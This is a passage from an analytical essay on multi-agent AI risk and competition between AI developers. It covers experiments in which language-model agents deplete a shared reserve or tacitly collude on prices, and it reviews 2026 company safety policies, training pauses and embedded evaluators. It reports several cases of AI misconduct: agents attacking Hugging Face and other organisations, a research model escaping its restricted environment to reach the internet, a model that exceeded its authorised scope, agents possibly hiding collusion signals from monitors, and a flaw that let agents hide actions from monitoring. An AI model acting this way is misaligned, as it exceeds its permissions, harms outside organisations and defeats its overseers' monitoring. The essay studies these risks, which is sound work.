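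The reserve refilled itself at a rate that depended on how much energy was left. If it held *S* out of a capacity of *K*, it gained

*r* × *S* × (1 − *S*/*K*)

each round, where *r* determines how fast it recovers. The gain is largest when the reserve is half full. Capacity was 60 kilowatt-hours (kWh), the reserve started at 30, and together the agents needed 11 kWh from it each night. In the harshest of the four main conditions, *r* was about 0.61. The reserve then gained at most 9.2 kWh a round, and this fell to 8.1 kWh when it held 20 and to 5.1 kWh when it held 10. Each agent could have kept the reserve at its starting level by reducing its demand by about 5%, as long as the storage stayed in full working order.

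The experiment used models from OpenAI, Google and xAI. When the reserve could refill as fast as the agents needed energy, all three kept it healthy. In the harshest condition, the agents almost emptied it within 24 rounds in 29 of 30 runs. They had to buy energy from outside, 93% to 99% of it in the second half of the run, so they themselves bore the consequences of their earlier withdrawals.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues describe this as a coordination failure. In Hammond and colleagues' terms it is closer to conflict, because each agent was looking after its own supply. Selfishness alone doesn't explain the outcome, though, because the researchers calculated that some purely self-interested users who planned ahead would preserve the reserve. These users discounted the future by 5% a round, so they valued energy ten rounds ahead at 60% of its present value. Users who discounted it by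 10% a round, and so valued that energy at 35%, used up the reserve. The models behaved much more like this second group. The cause could have been poor planning, a misunderstanding of how the reserve refills, or a failure to anticipate the others, but the experiment doesn't provide enough evidence to tell which.

Increasing the models' reasoning effort did not reliably help. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite depleted the reserve much less, and its average shortfall from the half-full level fell from 46% to 10%. The OpenAI and xAI models did no better.

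This experiment used the same prompt throughout, but *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) varied the instructions in a set of experiments that included competition for cheap computing time. Agents could pay a fee to move jobs up the queue, and some pairs fast-tracked each other's jobs while other agents waited. Warning agents to behave fairly was often not enough to stop such behaviour if it still benefited them and no rule prevented it.

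They found the same result in a simulated market, where sellers gradually began keeping prices high although nobody had told them to cooperate and they had no channel for making a deal. Telling the sellers not to collude also often failed. Unlike the agents that emptied the reserve, these sellers cooperated very well, which kept prices high for their customers.

A hypothetical market shows why it is hard to dissuade sellers from limiting output to raise prices. Two sellers with no costs each decide how much to produce, and the price is 12 minus their total output. If each maximises its own profit, both produce 4, the price is 4 and each earns 16. If both produce only 3, the price rises to 6 and each earns 18. Either could then earn 20.25 by producing 4.5 while the other stayed at 3, so the arrangement lasts only if each expects the other to retaliate. Agents that interact repeatedly can learn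 to expect retaliation without communicating.

*Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) proposes changing the sellers' incentives instead of their instructions. Under this scheme, a public set of rules specifies who may do what, what monitors can observe, how they record and review evidence, and which actions are penalized or rewarded. The aim is to make following the rules each agent's most profitable choice. A companion paper applies the scheme to pricing agents in a Cournot market, the kind just described.

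In the made-up market, collusion earns each seller an extra 2 per round. If monitors catch it a quarter of the time, the fine has to be more than 8 to make it unprofitable. If they catch it one time in twenty, the fine has to be more than 40, over twice what a colluding seller earns in a round. The remedy therefore depends heavily on detection, and Pierucci and colleagues warn that agents may be able to make detection harder by hiding signals in ordinary-looking prices or product descriptions.

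### Would better single systems have been enough?

Großmann argues that people must establish alignment anew at each level of organisation. Aligning individual models is enough to make them safe to deploy only if they stay safe when they interact. If the group needs a separate test, aligning each model has not guaranteed that the group is safe. The same problem arises when groups of AI systems deal with people and institutions, whose behaviour changes in response.

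Großmann supports this with several of the experiments above and others. In one, by Nakamura and colleagues, agents with a shared objective began to pursue conflicting goals when they could talk privately, although they sometimes talked of colluding without doing it. But Großmann grants that these studies use different notions of alignment, and that none showed that its agents were perfectly aligned before they interacted.

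This concession weakens the inference from the experiments. They show that a model can pass when tested alone and still behave badly in a group, but not that agents really trying to do what their principals wanted would have failed. Christiano could respond as he did to Critch on the production web, and say that an agent which stops writing to a colleague because the colleague worries about harm was never well aligned.

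His answer works better for some of the failures than for others:

| Failure | Would better single systems have prevented it? | Would different rules or roles? |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe proposals and software from teams | Sometimes. Opus 4.5 nearly closed two of the three gaps that Shen and colleagues measured | Usually. A safety lead and a safety document worked in most tests by Srinivasan and colleagues |
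| Groups stuck on an opinion | Yes, if the agents gave less weight to the majority | Probably, if each agent chose before seeing the others' choices |
| Depleted energy reserve | Yes, if the agents had planned further ahead | Yes, with an enforced limit on withdrawals |
| High prices from colluding sellers | Not through greater loyalty to the sellers | Yes, if monitors caught enough of it |
| Attack on Hugging Face | Yes, if agents had stopped on recognising that it was out of scope | Perhaps, if the agents had not known what their peers were doing |

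The agents needed a different kind of improvement in nearly every row. The energy agents needed more foresight rather than more loyalty, because they damaged the supply they were supposed to protect. Agents that follow a majority may need to rely more on their own judgement, but relying on it too much would stop them from learning from better-informed agents. Only the agents in the Hugging Face incident clearly needed to be more willing to respect limits they had already recognised.

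The pricing case is the hardest to explain with the single-system model. A seller that wants the highest lawful profit would welcome an agent that keeps prices up without breaking any rule, and making that agent more loyal could make collusion more stable. If the seller would rather compete fairly, a better-aligned agent would refuse to collude, so collusion would again be a failure of the single system.

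Großmann's claim also has support that doesn't depend on experiments, since loyal agents can still fail as a group when their owners' interests conflict or when each agent doesn't know what the others will do. Individual alignment therefore can't guarantee a good collective result, though these arguments don't establish how often the result will be bad. A good enough individual system might also notice the problem and propose a safety lead itself.

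The team experiments are weak evidence for the view that competition is the main danger. In each experiment, all the agents belonged to one principal, who could reorganise the team without anyone else's consent, so the failure is much easier to fix than a race between companies. A company that finds its software team unsafe can appoint a safety lead the same day, but nobody has authority over two rival companies.

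### Can groups of models stand in for companies and states?

Four models that drain a reserve may not do so for the same reason that four countries fail to limit their use of a shared resource, even though the result is similar. Huang and colleagues encourage such comparisons when they write that groups of agents reproduce failures familiar from human societies. Shen and colleagues leave the comparison between AI organisations and human ones to future work.

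The members of these groups are much more alike than companies or states. Each energy run used four copies of one model with identical needs and instructions. Identical agents are likely to make the same mistake at the same time. Companies are less likely to do so because they have different staff, information and plans. Mixed groups of agents might do better because one member notices what the others miss, or worse because the members find it harder to predict one another.

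The experiments also leave out many of the ways people cooperate. The energy agents could not talk, make promises, build reputations or punish anyone. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues cite the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who showed that communities can preserve shared resources through monitoring and penalties that increase with repeated offences. States can also negotiate for years. The experiments can show what happens without these institutions, but not whether real companies or governments would manage to create them.

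Language models have no stake in the outcome beyond what their instructions give them, and the wording of those instructions can strongly affect their choices. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which models chose differently when a game's description changed but its payoffs did not. A company's choices may also depend on how its managers see a situation, but a bankruptcy or a lost war does harm however anyone describes it. The energy results would be a better guide to how companies behave if they held up under several different prompts.

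Agents that represent different principals would make a closer comparison. In *The Coming Crisis of Multi-Agent Misalignment*, Carichon, Khandelwal and colleagues (2025) describe a scenario in which AI agents representing a charity, two governments and a transport company negotiate the delivery of medical aid after an earthquake. All of them want the aid to arrive, but the charity wants it to go where the need is greatest, each government puts its own citizens first, and the company wants to keep costs down. Experimenters could vary how loyal each agent is to its principal while keeping the rules of negotiation fixed, then vary the rules while keeping the agents fixed. This would separate the two models directly, and human negotiators could play the same roles for comparison.

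Experiments with AI agents become more realistic once companies use AI systems to set prices, write software or bid for shared computing time, because the agents are then the kind of system that does the work rather than stand-ins for human managers. Srinivasan and colleagues' results are therefore fairly direct evidence about the operations of a company that runs a team of programming agents. A government could not use them in the same way to judge whether a rival would honour a pause in AI development, because people still make that decision.

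## Do AI developers behave as the race models predict?

If AI companies are in a race, the models described earlier imply that each company will take fewer precautions when its rivals take fewer. They also imply that a company will rarely hold back alone, because it would lose ground to its rivals, and that it will ask for rules that bind everyone, since these would let it take more care without falling behind.

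Companies sometimes hold back alone even in the race models. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a team with a long lead can take more safety precautions than one with a short lead. In the model by Han and colleagues, developers take precautions without any regulator if skipping them is dangerous enough. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a firm that faces a high enough hazard slows down for a while even if its rival never does. A short pause by a company that fears for itself therefore fits a race quite well, but a long pause would be much harder to explain if the company had a close rival and the danger mainly threatened other people.

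### Safety policies that refer to rivals

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out how the company handles models that could cause severe harm. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause saying it may adjust its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its own safeguards at a more protective level. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism.

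The clause is close to a written version of the first prediction, and its conditions don't change that much. If one developer in the two-developer example with *t* = 2 and *e* = 1 lowers its safety level from 0.5 to 0.2, the other's best reply falls from 0.5 to 0.35. The second developer is still more careful than its rival, as OpenAI promises to be, but less careful than before. The condition on overall risk also becomes easier to meet as rivals become more careless, because a second dangerous system adds less risk once a similar one is on the market. The promise to announce any adjustment is more useful, since it should let outsiders see whether OpenAI ever acts on the clause.

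Anthropic's policy changed more. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by an AI governance research organisation, explains that the original policy committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic dropped this pledge on 24 February 2026. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the new policy's reasoning that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". In a statement to Business Insider, reported by Firstpost, the company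 cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

Anthropic's new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) does not rule out a pause. The newsletter Transformer reported in *The end of voluntary pauses* (February 2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The leader in *Racing to the Precipice* likewise takes fewer precautions when its lead is narrower. The policy also has a section of recommendations for the whole industry and an appendix of commitments related to competitors, and Anthropic kept both in its July revision.

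Competition may not be the only reason for the change. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that under the old rule, once a model reached a certain threshold, Anthropic would stop training unless it could be certain that the AI would be safe. Even a company with no rivals would struggle to be certain of that, and might prefer a more flexible policy. Companies also have a reason to blame competitors for unpopular decisions, because it looks better to be forced into a decision than to make it for revenue. Still, both companies' policies refer to their rivals, though the companies could have justified those policies in other ways.

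### Asking for limits on everyone

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the American government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever became necessary. The signatories included senior executives, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026). OpenAI endorsed the idea as a company. Its statement, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, said that the world might at some point need to pace progress, and that OpenAI hoped to contribute to government-led work alongside other laboratories.

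As the third prediction leads us to expect, the signatories wanted a way for everyone to slow down together and did not ask their own employers to slow down immediately. Axios described the situation as a prisoner's dilemma in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), but the letter fits a stag hunt equally well.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive went further. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models", and warned that commercial incentives could cause a race to the bottom. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* explains that his view had hardened because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He thought that even an extra year or two before models reached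 critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time to improve alignment.

Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law makes this difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed itself to the first step whatever its rivals did. That step exposes a company to criticism but takes little time away from development. Slower progress would put a company behind its rivals, and Amodei proposed it only as a joint measure. He also insisted that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies, and he supported restrictions on sales of advanced chips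 to China.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the industry should pace the development of frontier AI and promised to adopt embedded evaluators too. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote that Amodei was right. But Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he thought research was unlikely to slow. He suggested that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. This would protect customers from untested products, but companies would still race to build more capable systems internally.

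Mark Zuckerberg of Meta did not fit the third prediction. In September 2026, the Indian news outlet ETV Bharat reported that he had implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, citing Meta's own decision to delay a Muse model over safety and security concerns. He may have been right that companies will delay unsafe products without an agreement. Another possibility is that Meta was behind its competitors and did not want a rule that would keep it there. Alberto argues in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Anthropic and OpenAI dominated the frontier and that others would find it hard to catch up. A race model with unequal players can therefore explain why a leader wants limits and a follower doesn't, so the third prediction is less informative than it first appears.

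A leader may also want limits for reasons unrelated to safety. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts Amodei's description of a race to the bottom but points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. He objects to letting the industry regulate itself. Amodei could be sincere and still benefit from a slowdown that preserved his company's lead. Altman's support is slightly better evidence of real concern, because on Karpf's account Anthropic was beating OpenAI, and a company in second place gains less from keeping the current ranking. But Altman gave up little by agreeing in principle, since the steps that would slow development depended on other companies and governments.

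Amodei (2026) returned to the subject in November with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which proposed principles for AI legislation and listed voluntary actions that Anthropic had taken towards them. He argued that the size of the risk depends on the choices of the people who build AI, including whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold back a model when something looks wrong. Much of the disagreement between the two models is over whether willingness is enough, or whether competition penalizes developers for holding back and so makes a requirement necessary.

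### The pauses of 2026

Several companies also paused some work on their own while they were asking for joint limits. Most of the pauses affected *reinforcement learning* (RL), a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results.

| Company | What it held back | Background | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | RL training of its latest models intended for release | Its agents had attacked Hugging Face in July | Two weeks |
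| OpenAI | Its largest planned RL run | The same attack | Until 28 August |
| OpenAI | Training of its most capable models | A research model had gained limited internet access in September | 11 days, until 1 October |
| OpenAI | The public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | In internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope | Shelved |
| Anthropic | Higher-risk RL environments and outside cybersecurity evaluations | Its models had entered real organisations' systems from test environments | Several weeks for the RL environments |
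| Meta | A Muse model | Safety and security concerns | A delay |

In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI gave the date it restarted its largest run. Reuters reported the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra the same month, and Anthropic described its own pauses in an August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

These decisions are the best evidence against the second prediction, because they were expensive and not rare. OpenAI wrote in August that meeting its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". The company did not make its return to training depend on what rivals did. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) quotes its reasons for holding back the largest run, which were to first assess the model's behaviour, validate its safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment through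 smaller experiments.

But the pauses were limited. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the first covered only some aspects of training, and that smaller-scale training and evaluation continued while the largest run was on hold. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI described its new measures as part of a broader tightening of standards, not just a reaction to the attack. At the same briefing, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, spoke of "an incredible feeling of urgency" to make progress and to prepare for similar development elsewhere. Both statements could fit a company that wants to be careful and is also watching its rivals.

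The September pause gave more detailed evidence of how a company uses the time. OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their own restricted environments. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in the configuration of OpenAI's services, which let them escape, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws, tightened its network restrictions and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems before resuming training. It said it had found no route to the internet that agents could trivially use without its monitors detecting them.

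Outsiders had not checked all of this work. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that two safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, announced on 22 October that they had found several new vulnerabilities in a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched every vulnerability that affected its safeguards in use, but the two organisations had not verified the repairs.

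OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August, and about three weeks later one of its models got onto the internet again. On the multi-agent explanation, the company may have restarted before it was ready because waiting risked letting competitors get ahead. On the single-system explanation, such agents may be hard to contain, and a company under no time pressure might have missed the same configuration error. The second pause shows that the first had not solved the problem, but we can't tell from it whether OpenAI would have waited longer without competitors.

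### Restraint or repair?

OpenAI's pauses followed attacks by its own agents on other organisations, and a company in that position has several selfish reasons to stop. Similarly, a car maker that discovers faulty brakes stops selling the car until it has fixed them, and few people would call this a sacrifice, even if the company is competing fiercely with many others.

Developers have a legal incentive to prevent their agents from misbehaving. OpenAI told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and any of them might seek compensation or complain to a regulator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that the Federal Trade Commission, an American consumer protection and competition agency, had opened an investigation of the industry. Developers also have reputations to protect, particularly if they want to raise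 money. They need to satisfy customers too, and a business that gives an AI agent access to its files needs to know that the agent will stay within its instructions. John Strand, who owns a security company, thinks many AI companies expect oversight to slow them down and forget that a model "going rogue is an actual business risk", according to Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*.

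If he is right, the alignment tax on fixing this kind of fault was low or even negative, and the race models don't cover such a fix.

Competition can still affect how long such a repair lasts. In an example with invented figures, a company is deciding whether to stop training for 11 days. If it continues, there is a 30% chance of another breakout, which would cost it $1 billion in compensation and lost business, so its expected loss is $300 million. A pause that removed this danger would be worthwhile if each day of delay cost less than about $27 million. A monopoly might lose $10 million a day, because its customers would wait. If the company had a close rival, some customers would leave, and it might lose $35 million a day and so continue training.

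Now suppose that a breakout would also do $1 billion of damage to people who could never recover their losses. The pause is then worthwhile for society as a whole up to a cost of about $55 million a day. If delay costs the company between $27 million and $55 million a day, it will continue even though the public would be better off if it stopped. When a company pauses, we can tell that pressure from its rivals was too weak to outweigh its own reasons for stopping, but not whether it would have stopped to protect anyone else.

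The pauses therefore don't all count equally against the race models. A halt after a public attack is weak evidence, since even a company that cared only about profit might order one. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is somewhat stronger evidence, because it followed internal tests and the company gave up a planned release. But a model that exceeds its authorised scope would also have been a legal and commercial risk to OpenAI. Meta's delay could also have served its commercial interests. The strongest evidence would be a long and expensive delay over a risk that customers couldn't see, that no court would hold the company liable for, and that a close rival was ignoring. None of the six decisions in the table clearly fits this description.

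The evidence for the race models has a similar weakness. We can read what OpenAI and Anthropic wrote about their rivals, but we can't observe how the same companies would have handled the same technical problems in 2026 without competitors. A monopoly might have kept Anthropic's old pledge and paused for six months in August. It might also have dropped the pledge because investors were impatient, or because its managers believed that faster progress would save lives. Amodei wrote that failing to build AI would deprive humanity of its benefits, and that concern would put pressure on a developer even if it had no competitors.

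The record also contains mainly the decisions that companies chose to disclose. A company has a reason to announce a pause, but it has strong reasons not to disclose that it cut two weeks of testing because a rival was about to release a model. Counting public pauses therefore overstates how often companies resist competitive pressure, and counting public complaints about rivals could overstate how often they yield to it.

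### What became of the promises

On 29 September 2026, the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other large developers signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, pledging that their companies would work with independent external auditors or evaluators. According to a CNBC report in Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), President Trump praised the executives for their "tremendous self-policing" and signalled that he would let the companies regulate themselves. The developers had asked for rules that would bind their rivals, but the accord is voluntary, so any of them can break the pledge. Such a pledge could help in a stag hunt, where each developer does best to keep it if the others do, but not in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does better by breaking it whatever the others do.

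Anthropic carried out its part fairly quickly. On 15 October 2026, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had begun to give a team from METR access like that of an employee. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access to internal systems broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They may publish their findings without prior approval, apart from limited redactions of material such as customer data and some details of model architecture.

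Anthropic had already named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, and this choice attracted more criticism. Tom's Guide points out that the two companies have run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025, and that Anthropic will pay Accenture for the evaluation. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the companies they assess. Jacob Krell, a security consultant quoted by Global Security Mag, doubts that even METR's team of six can audit a leading AI company, because they will have as much internal material to read as the employees do and must also design their own tests.

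OpenAI moved more slowly. In October it dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive company information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed the reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the agreements OpenAI signed on 16 November with four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and Transluce. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months inside the company to find out whether its models could covertly work against their developers and whether its safeguards would detect this. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest RL run to date, and Goodfire will study the models' internal workings.

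Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues they fall short of what Altman promised on 12 September. The assessors get the resources each evaluation needs, but not the general access an employee has. Apollo can publish what staff tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, though it may say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

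Anthropic committed itself first, and its main rival, OpenAI, then did something similar but weaker. The same thing happens in the two-developer race model when one developer can commit first. The other then chooses less safety than the first, but more than it would have chosen otherwise. The comparison is limited, because evaluators don't slow a company down much and OpenAI had also signed the accord. But it suggests that one company's voluntary step can improve another's behaviour, as Amodei hoped when he described a "race to the top".

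Embedded evaluators may not change any decisions about training. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluation "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on what companies decide to build. An evaluator who reports that a model is unsafe makes it harder for the company to claim ignorance, but the company can still release the model.

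### The race between governments

A second race, between the United States and China, hindered the companies' appeals. Alberto reports that Trump rejected a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins", while the Chinese response dismissed Amodei's proposal as a "Cold War playbook". *Global Times*, a Chinese newspaper, called it an attempt to preserve American dominance. Amodei made this response easier by seeking to restrict China's access to chips while asking it to cooperate eventually. A company that wants its government to restrain every domestic rival therefore has to persuade a government that is worried about foreign competition.

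The United States and China agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November, Berkowitz (2026) reported on 26 September in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. China called dialogue with the United States an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026).

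Before Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November, Scott Bessent, the American Treasury secretary, said the two sides wanted to prevent misunderstandings, share good practice for testing advanced models, keep human judgement in control, and create a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. None of these aims would limit how fast either country develops AI, so a government could support all of them and still try as hard as ever to win the race. Achieving them would make a race less likely to end in an accident, much as a hotline between nuclear powers makes accidental war less likely.

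After the leaders discussed AI in Shenzhen, Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. On the same trip, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

An agreement on human control would prevent the version of Critch's flash war in which a system retaliates automatically, but not the one in which people act on a system's false report. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American research organisation, told VOA that China's army has sought to use AI to decide and act faster than its adversaries, and that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless clear limits set out which decisions people must make. An army that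 stops to check each recommendation could then fall behind, like a company in the production web that stops to consult its board.

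## Where should effort go if both models are partly right?

In the two-developer race, a lower alignment tax leads both developers to take more precautions, so research on single systems also eases the competition. But that model assumes developers can't choose how powerful a system to deploy. If they can, safer methods may lead them to deploy one they would otherwise have held back. Economists call this *risk compensation*, as when some drivers go faster because they have better brakes.

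### When safer technology fails to lower the risk

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states competing to use a new technology for a decisive military or political advantage. Each state's knowledge of the technology grows by chance, and a state that masters it can use it without danger. Until then, a state can wait, deploy a weaker version that it understands fairly well, or deploy the most powerful version it can build. Each state loses 1 unit of utility if there is a disaster, and a state that loses the race loses *e* units, where *e* represents the enmity between the two.

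The table applies the paper's model to two tied states, each one step short of mastery, using values from the paper's charts. The weaker version causes a disaster in 5% of attempts and leaves the race undecided in half of them. The powerful version leaves it undecided in only 5%. Where the model has two equilibria, the figures are for the safer one, as in the paper.

| Risk of disaster each time a state uses the powerful version | Overall risk if *e* = 0.3 | Overall risk if *e* = 0.6 |
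|---|---|---|
| 25% | 9% | 26% |
| 15% | 16% | 16% |
| 6% | 6% | 6% |

When enmity is low and the powerful version is very dangerous, both states use the weaker one. If researchers cut the powerful version's danger from 25% to 15%, both states switch to it, and the overall risk nearly doubles. Researchers would have to cut its danger to about 8% to bring the overall risk back to its original level. When enmity is high, both states already use the powerful version, so any reduction in its danger lowers the overall risk.

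Safety knowledge therefore fails to lower the total risk when it is good enough to end the states' restraint but not good enough to offset that loss. The formal result also requires the weaker version to be fairly safe and moderately effective, since otherwise the states would have no attractive alternative to the powerful one. Reducing enmity never raises the risk in the equilibria that Stafford and colleagues study, but it makes a modest technical improvement more likely to backfire.

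They suggest that researchers should sometimes wait to share safety results until they can reduce the danger substantially, or work on making a less powerful version of the technology safer. Their main example is fully autonomous weapons, which major powers have hesitated to field for fear of horrific mistakes. A partial safety improvement could end that hesitation long before the weapons are reliable.

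The model describes states and weapons, so it applies to AI companies only by analogy. Safety research should help where companies already release their most capable systems. It carries more risk where a company is holding a system back. For example, a technique that mostly kept the shelved GPT-6.1 Astra within its authorised scope might persuade OpenAI to release it.

How much companies compensate also depends on how they decide when to deploy. Critch argued that better reliability mostly brings faster deployment. Christiano pointed out that this assumes companies deploy at a fixed level of reliability. He thought they more plausibly deploy when reliability and other qualities, such as speed, add up to enough. Suppose a system gains one point a month in reliability and one in usefulness. A company that waits for 6 points of reliability deploys after six months, and so does one that waits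 for a total of 12 points. If research doubles the growth in reliability, the first company deploys after three months with the same 6 points of reliability, and the second deploys after four months with 8. Under Christiano's rule, the public has less time before deployment but gets a more reliable system.

### Does any technical field help whoever uses it?

Critch argued more broadly in 2024 that every advance in AI safety or alignment can be misused, so whether it helps depends on who receives it and what they do with it. An obedient system will help its user build an unsafe one if asked, for instance by writing the code. Companies also use advances in alignment almost immediately to ship products and build internal tools faster. He concluded that no area of technical research is sure to help humanity, and that researchers have to think about how companies and governments will apply their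 work.

He thought speed could sometimes help. He had welcomed the quick release of GPT-4 because it helped the public understand what was coming, and he thought earlier progress could be safer than a sudden jump after years of accumulating computing power.

One commenter replied that a field can be worth working on without being certain to help. If the danger from AI systems that nobody can direct is much larger than the danger from systems that obey the wrong people, making systems more obedient lowers the expected risk even if some people misuse them. Suppose the first danger is 20% and the second 10%, and a new technique halves the first but raises the second by a third. The total falls from 30% to about 23%. If the first danger is instead 10% and the second 20%, the same technique raises the total to about 32%. This reply doesn't refute Critch's claim, but without an estimate of the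 two dangers, the claim gives an alignment researcher no reason to change fields. Another commenter similarly noted that ball bearings are not perfect spheres either, and that the useful question is how good the approximation is.

The best-known test case is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the model is trained to produce the kind they prefer. Alignment researchers, including Christiano, helped develop it, and it later helped make ChatGPT a commercial success. In 2023 Christiano argued that this work had done little to speed up the industry, because training models to imitate good answers works nearly as well for most products, and because companies would eventually have adopted human feedback anyway. He also thought that avoiding it would have led people to underestimate what the models could do, making later progress more abrupt,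 and that it was a necessary step towards supervising systems whose work people can't judge unaided.

His defence is strong on timing, because a researcher who declines to do the work achieves little if someone else does it a year later. It is less reassuring about quality, because a method developed for alignment can also train a system to seek approval if a company applies it carelessly. The flattery in GPT-4o, for example, came partly from a reward signal based on users' reactions. Critch would presumably see this as an example of his point.

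### Will companies pay for cooperation?

In *Some AI research areas*, Critch rated existing fields in 2020 by how much they might reduce the risk of human extinction. He gave preference learning, which teaches a system what its user wants, 1 out of 10. He gave 7 to computational social choice, the study of how to combine many people's preferences. He also gave 8 to interpretability, which studies the inner workings of individual models, so he didn't give low scores to all work on single systems.

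Critch's reasoning was largely about who would fund the research. A company can't sell an assistant that ignores its users, so it will fund work on obedience whether or not anybody worries about extinction. But no company earns much by helping its rivals, their customers and the public share control of powerful systems. He therefore expected the market to neglect cooperation and wanted more researchers who care about extinction to work on it.

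Christiano replies that companies may stop funding alignment research before the problem is solved, because customers will settle for systems that only seem obedient. The company whose system pays customers' bills would fund research to prevent wrong payments, which customers notice, but it has less reason to look for transfers that the system leaves out of its summaries. This part of alignment is therefore also neglected by Critch's own standard.

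In Shulman's view, cooperation between AI systems could largely wait, but coordination among their developers could not. On that view, there is still plenty of work to do under the multi-agent model, though more of it is for diplomats and regulators than for computer scientists.

Shah disagreed with Critch about the relative size of the risks. He accepted that companies had strong incentives to align their systems, so he put the risk of an existential catastrophe from misalignment at only about 10% if nobody did extra work out of concern for the long term. He still thought misalignment deserved a higher priority than the governance problems Critch had in mind.

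Shah's argument concerns the total size of each risk, while Critch's concerns how much one more researcher could reduce it. Suppose misalignment poses a 10% risk even after companies have done all the alignment work that is profitable, and failures of cooperation pose a 5% risk. An extra researcher should still work on cooperation if they could remove more than twice as large a share of its risk. That is quite possible in a small field where nobody has done the easy work yet. Critch would also dispute the 5%, since he put the risk from a race between cultures at 10% or more.

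Critch's category now includes two kinds of work with different commercial incentives. A company that sells teams of AI agents has a reason to make them work well together, because it can keep most of the benefit. It has much less reason to make its agents cooperate with a rival's, or to protect people who are not its customers, so Critch's argument that the category is neglected now applies mainly to this second kind of work.

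### Changing the payoffs

Research is not the only use for effort. Governments and companies can also change what developers gain from taking risks.

| Remedy | Which model motivates it | What somebody must verify | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability for harm | Both, since it makes carelessness expensive with or without rivals | Which system did the harm, and how much | The company can't pay, or victims can't prove the cause |
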